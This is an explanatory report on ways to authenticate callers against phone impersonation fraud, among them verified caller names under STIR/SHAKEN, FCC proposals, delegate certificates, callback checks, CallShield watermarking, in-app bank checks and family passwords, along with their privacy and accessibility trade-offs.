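A verified caller name appears on the screen with the number, sometimes with a logo and the reason for the call. Companies sell this as branded calling. The open version, Rich Call Data, is a set of standards that adds these details to STIR/SHAKEN.

If the bank wants its name to appear when it calls a customer, it first submits its name, logo and usual reasons for calling to its phone company or a vetting company. When the bank places a call, its provider adds the name to the signed token that already contains the number, or to a second token beside it. The logo is sent as a web link, and the token can include a digital fingerprint of the image so that nobody can swap it unnoticed. The customer's carrier checks the signature and passes the name to the phone.

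The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) compares the three standards. The two from the IETF, published in July 2025, only recommend vetting the name. The third, from ATIS, requires vetting and allows a name only on a call with an A attestation. Under that rule, at most about a third of US calls could have shown a signed name in August 2026, because the rest arrived without an A attestation. A bank's call that crosses older equipment loses both the name and the signature, so it looks like an impostor's call that never had either.

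A signed name proves that a particular company vouched for the name, which is more than an A attestation provides. This helps against rented numbers, because an impostor can correctly get an A for a rented number but should not be able to display a bank's name with it. But the protection depends on the vetting, and a company with a vague but genuine name like "Account Security Services" might pass.

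Branded Calling ID, a service from CTIA, uses independent companies to vet the number, the name and the reason for the call, according to TransNexus, which sells branded calling software. CTIA told the FCC in 2025 that T-Mobile and Verizon had built the service into their networks. That makes it available to a large share of American mobile customers, but CTIA's statement doesn't show how many calls carry a name. Hiya, TNS, TransUnion and others sell their own versions, and some of these are at least partly proprietary.

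Most of the evidence that branded calling helps is about whether people answer the phone. In a TNS survey that the FCC cites, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed a name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it also gave a reason for the call. TransUnion claims that customers are "up to 105%" more likely to answer a branded call. Both companies sell the service, and neither company's figures measure fraud. An impostor who obtained a false name would presumably also get more people to answer.

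### The October 2025 proposal and the case against it

Some phones show a green tick or similar mark when a call has an A attestation. The FCC thinks people may mistake this mark for a guarantee that the call is legitimate. In October 2025 it proposed requiring carriers that send such a mark to a customer's phone to also send a verified caller name. The company supplying the name would have to take reasonable measures to check it.

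Carriers could comply by dropping the mark altogether, and the FCC asked whether they would. It also asked about stronger options, such as requiring Rich Call Data on all internet-based networks or refusing an A to any call from an unidentified caller. The second option could remove the A from many legitimate calls in the short term, because a provider that signs calls for a reseller often doesn't know who the caller is.

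The proposal leaves open what counts as a reasonable check. The FCC raised the possibility of a contract in which customers promise to use only names they are entitled to. It has since proposed to stop accepting general promises about numbers as grounds for an A-level attestation, so it would be odd to accept them for names, which people are more likely to believe than numbers.

The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments* (2026) support accurate names but ask the FCC to wait for stronger safeguards. Callers who already rent numbers in bulk to hide their identity could also adopt misleading names, and careless providers would pass them on. The filing's example is SK Teleco, which signed more than 97% of the fake Walmart calls that the call-blocking firm YouMail identified between May 2024 and March 2025. Other providers kept accepting its traffic despite repeated tracebacks. Under the proposal,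 a company like this could be responsible for checking the name.

In its *Reply Comments* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center argues that inaccurate caller information is "worse than no caller identification information at all" because it creates a false sense of security. It cites calls that ZipDX documented, in which the branded name on the screen differed from the name the caller gave. These callers also used a different number for each call and ignored requests to stop. The examples show that branded calling has displayed some misleading names, but they don't give a failure rate or show that anyone obtained a bank's name.

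Whether false names would outweigh the benefit depends on how many impostors get them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a missing name makes customers suspicious enough to halve an impostor's success rate, while a false name multiplies it by five. Total fraud would then rise if more than one impostor call in nine carried a false name. Vetting therefore has to be part of the system from the start, because even a system that stops most false names could do harm if people trust it completely.

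Comments were due on January 5, 2026, and replies on February 3 (Federal Register, 2025). The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in May, still calls the rule a proposal. It also acknowledges that some branded calling services are only as good as STIR/SHAKEN and the providers' identity checks.

### Delegate certificates

Honest calls from the bank's outside call centre get only a B attestation by default, because its provider didn't assign the bank's number.

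A delegate certificate fixes this. The provider that assigned the number gives the bank a certificate covering that number, and the bank can let the call centre use it. The call centre signs a token with the matching private key and hands the call to its own provider. That provider confirms that the certificate covers the number and came from the right company, and can then give the call an A attestation. A certificate can also restrict which names its holder may display, so that a call centre working for one bank can't show another bank's name.

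A delegate certificate is stronger than a letter of authorisation because software can check it on every call and it stops working when it expires. It might also help with resold service. The FCC asks whether resellers, which know the caller, could use delegate certificates to send a verified name to the provider that signs the call.

Delegate certificates don't close any of the four routes on their own, since an impostor who rents a number can also get a certificate for it. But they would make a B more informative, because if honest call centres could easily get an A, carriers would have better reason to distrust calls without one. The number's provider, the caller and the signing provider would all have to adopt the certificates for this to work.

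### Calling the number back automatically

People can check a call from their bank by hanging up and ringing the bank's number. Wang, Delavar and colleagues (2023), in *Spoofing Against Spoofing*, automated a version of this. Their system, Caller ID Verification, tests whether the caller can receive a call to the number on the screen:

1. The bank calls with a flag in its caller name that asks for a check. The customer's phone holds the call without ringing.
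2. The customer's phone calls the displayed number and hangs up before anyone answers. This missed call shows four random digits where the caller's number would normally be.
3. The bank's phone reads the digits and returns them over the original call as keypad tones.
4. The customer's phone rings and shows whether the digits matched.

If an impostor has faked the bank's number, the missed call goes to the bank, so the impostor never sees the digits. The system still connects the call, but with a warning. The person answering doesn't notice the delay, but the caller waits longer for the phone to ring.

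The researchers built versions of the check for internet phones, mobiles and landlines without help from a phone company. The fastest version took an average of 4.7 seconds between internet phones. The check took about 13 seconds between landlines, 20 between mobiles and 29 between a landline and a mobile, the slowest combination. Much of the delay came from makeshift equipment. The Android app, for example, had to play the tones through the phone's speaker and pick them up with its microphone. Keypad codes sent over analogue lines all arrived correctly once the tones and the gaps between them were long enough, though the researchers made only 20 attempts per setting.

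An impostor who guesses has a one in 10,000 chance of matching four digits, so an AI campaign of 10,000 calls would produce one false "verified" result on average. Six digits would cut the chance to one in a million, and the tests suggest that longer codes add hardly any delay to calls between internet phones.

The system needs no certificates and works on older networks. It also works on calls from abroad without the foreign provider's cooperation, so a country could adopt it alone. But both the caller and the recipient must have it, on their phones or in their networks. A bank that shows its main number on a call centre's calls would have to forward each challenge to the right employee. Carriers would also need to let the missed calls through, since US providers can now block calls from invalid numbers, such as four random digits. Wang and colleagues suggest that networks could eventually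 exchange the digits in signalling messages instead.

Caller ID Verification assumes an attacker who can show any number but can't intercept calls, which excludes SIM swaps. After a swap, the missed call used for verification reaches the thief. An impostor who rents a number also passes, because the number really is theirs. Caller ID Verification therefore stops only impostors who fake a number, though it relies on better evidence than a provider's word.

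### A secret hidden in the sound of the call

*CallShield* checks a secret key instead of a number, so renting a number doesn't help an impostor. A bank and its customer must share the key before the call, perhaps when the customer opens an account. Relatives could also share a key.

During a call, software on both phones hides data in the speech as a watermark, a change too slight for most listeners to notice. The watermark carries 25 bits a second. The caller's phone sends a short signal that it wants to authenticate, and the customer's phone replies with a challenge made of 64 random bits and a 64-bit session code. The caller's phone combines the challenge with the secret key and returns a 128-bit answer that nobody could practically calculate without the key. The customer's phone does the same calculation, compares the answers and sends a closing signal. An impersonator can't reuse a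 recording of an earlier call because each call has a new challenge.

The low data rate makes this slow. The software expands both the challenge and the answer from 128 bits to 511 so that the receiving phone can correct up to 55 wrong bits in each. Those two messages alone take about 41 seconds. The whole exchange took 55 seconds when it worked the first time and usually a little over a minute with retries. An impostor can tell a frightening story in that time, though getting the victim to move money generally takes longer.

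On clear audio, authentication succeeded 86% of the time on the first try and 99.2% of the time within three tries. With the most damaging type of distortion at the level used for the retry tests, the rates were 62% and 95%. The system never accepted a caller without the key, so the practical problem is that it sometimes rejects honest callers, about one in 125 after three tries on clear audio.

These results come from recorded phone conversations sent through a simulated phone line. The simulation added noise, echo, filtering, delay and changes in volume, but the listed distortions don't include the speech compression that mobile networks use. That compression discards sound that listeners won't miss, which could include a watermark. Many first-attempt failures involved silence or sparse sound. The challenge has to travel in the customer's own audio, so the software might not have enough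 speech to work with if the customer mostly listens.

*CallShield* assumes an attacker who can fake the number, clone the voice and replay old calls, but can't obtain the key or compromise a carrier. Under those assumptions, it prevents impersonation through a faked, rented or stolen number, because moving a number to another SIM doesn't move the key. Unlike synthetic-speech detection, it would accept a bank's own AI agent and reject a human impostor. It proves only that the right device is on the line, so a thief with the caller's unlocked phone would pass.

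Carriers don't have to take part, but phone makers probably would have to, because apps on iPhones and most Android phones can't ordinarily alter the sound of a mobile call. Each pair of callers also needs its own key, which is manageable for a family but harder for a bank with ten million customers.

### Checks that bypass the phone network

A bank can avoid most of this engineering by using the app its customers already have. When someone calls claiming to be from the bank, the customer opens the app, which shows whether the bank is on a call with them. The app gets this information from the bank's own records over a secure internet connection, so the check doesn't depend on the caller ID. The British bank Monzo added a check like this in 2023.

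The bank should count only calls it placed itself. Otherwise an impostor could call the bank posing as the customer, and the app might show a genuine call in progress. The check also doesn't help when an impostor uses a stolen number to pose as the customer to the bank, because the bank is the one being deceived.

Calling back needs no new technology. Ofcom, cited by Wang and colleagues, advises people to hang up and ring the organisation to check whether the call was genuine. The customer should get the number from a bank card or statement, not from the caller. In the UK, customers of most large banks can dial 159 instead. Calling back works against an impostor who uses a faked or rented number, but fails if the impostor has taken over the number the customer calls.

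Families can agree on a password. The FBI recommended this in December 2024, and at least one family in the interview study of blind and low-vision people used code words. A password works on any channel and doesn't depend on recognising a voice. But it is the same every time, so anyone who learns it can reuse it. An impostor could call one relative to get the password and then use it on another, and with AI the extra call takes little effort. The person who receives the call should therefore ask for the password and never offer it.

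There is little good evidence that these methods reduce fraud. Banks rarely publish how often customers use an in-app check or what happens afterwards, and a family that avoids a loss has little reason to report the attempt.

The table assumes that the person answering insists on the proof and that the proof works as intended.

| Method | Who must adopt it | Faked number | Rented number | Stolen number | Messaging app |
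|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified caller name | Caller, providers and phone makers | Stops it | Stops it if vetting works | No | No |
| Delegate certificate | Caller and providers | Helps indirectly | No | No | No |
| Caller ID Verification | Both phones or their networks | Stops it | No | No | No |
| CallShield | Both phones | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Untested |
| In-app check, for calls claiming to be the bank | Bank and customer | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
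| Call-back to a known number | Recipient | Stops it | Stops it | No | Stops it |
| Family password | Family members | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

### When the impostor has an excuse

Suppose a mother gets a call from an unknown number. The caller, using a clone of her son's voice, says he has lost his phone, borrowed a stranger's and needs money immediately.

An impostor who claims to be the son calling from a borrowed phone can explain away almost every missing proof. The verified name might be a stranger's, as it would be if the son really had borrowed a phone. Caller ID Verification could correctly mark the number as verified, but that wouldn't show who was calling. CallShield would find no key, but a borrowed phone wouldn't have one either.

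The password is the best defence here because the son still has it if he loses his phone. The mother can also ring his usual number. If he answers, she knows the call was false, but if he doesn't, she has learned little and should try someone who might be with him. An impostor may say that he is too upset to remember the password, so the family has to agree beforehand that nobody sends money without it.

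The other difficult case is an impostor who persuades the victim to leave the phone call for a messaging app, as the typical victim of telephone fraud in Japan did in 2025. Nothing the carrier provides extends to the app, so a missing name might have made the victim suspicious of the first call but can't affect the video chat that follows.

The bank's app still works, because the customer can open it during a chat and see that the bank isn't calling. But it can't be used to check a supposed police officer. The victim has to ring the police on a published number, and fraudsters often tell victims to keep the matter secret to stop them from making that call. Romance-baiting is harder still to check, because the fraudster poses as a new friend instead of someone the victim knows, so there is no password to ask for and no trusted number to call.

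### Privacy, small firms and relay calls

A domestic violence shelter may be unable to show its name for the same reason it hides its number. Under the ATIS standard, a carrier must not pass Rich Call Data to the recipient's phone if the caller has asked for privacy. That keeps the shelter's name off the screen, but if people learn to reject unnamed calls, fewer will answer calls from the shelter.

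Ordinary callers have reasons for privacy too. The FCC asks whether providers should check personal names against government identity documents, and how the rules should treat nicknames, children on family plans and people who call crisis lines. The reason for a call can also be sensitive. Signed tokens aren't encrypted, so every company on the route could read "test results" in a clinic's token. CallShield exposes less because only the two phones hold the key.

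Small companies may struggle with the cost. The Consumer Access & Choice Coalition, which represents small providers, told the FCC that making A-level attestation depend on collecting callers' identity data would be expensive and erode privacy, according to Mondaq's *FCC Robocall Proceeding*. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Summary of Caller Identification Further Notice* warns that proprietary branded calling can be costly and isn't uniform. A plumber who can't afford it might start to look suspicious beside a bank whose calls display a logo.

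Relay services for Deaf people complicate several of these methods, because another company places the call and an interpreter may speak for the caller. The FCC asks whether the recipient sees the caller's details or the relay centre's. Showing the centre's name hides who is calling, but someone would have to confirm that the centre is acting for the caller before the caller's name could be shown instead. With Caller ID Verification, the relay company would probably have to answer the challenge. CallShield would have to put its watermark in the interpreter's speech, so the relay company might need access to the caller's secret key. A family password would also pass through the interpreter. A Deaf customer can use the bank's in-app check directly, because it shows text on a screen and doesn't depend on whose voice is on the line.
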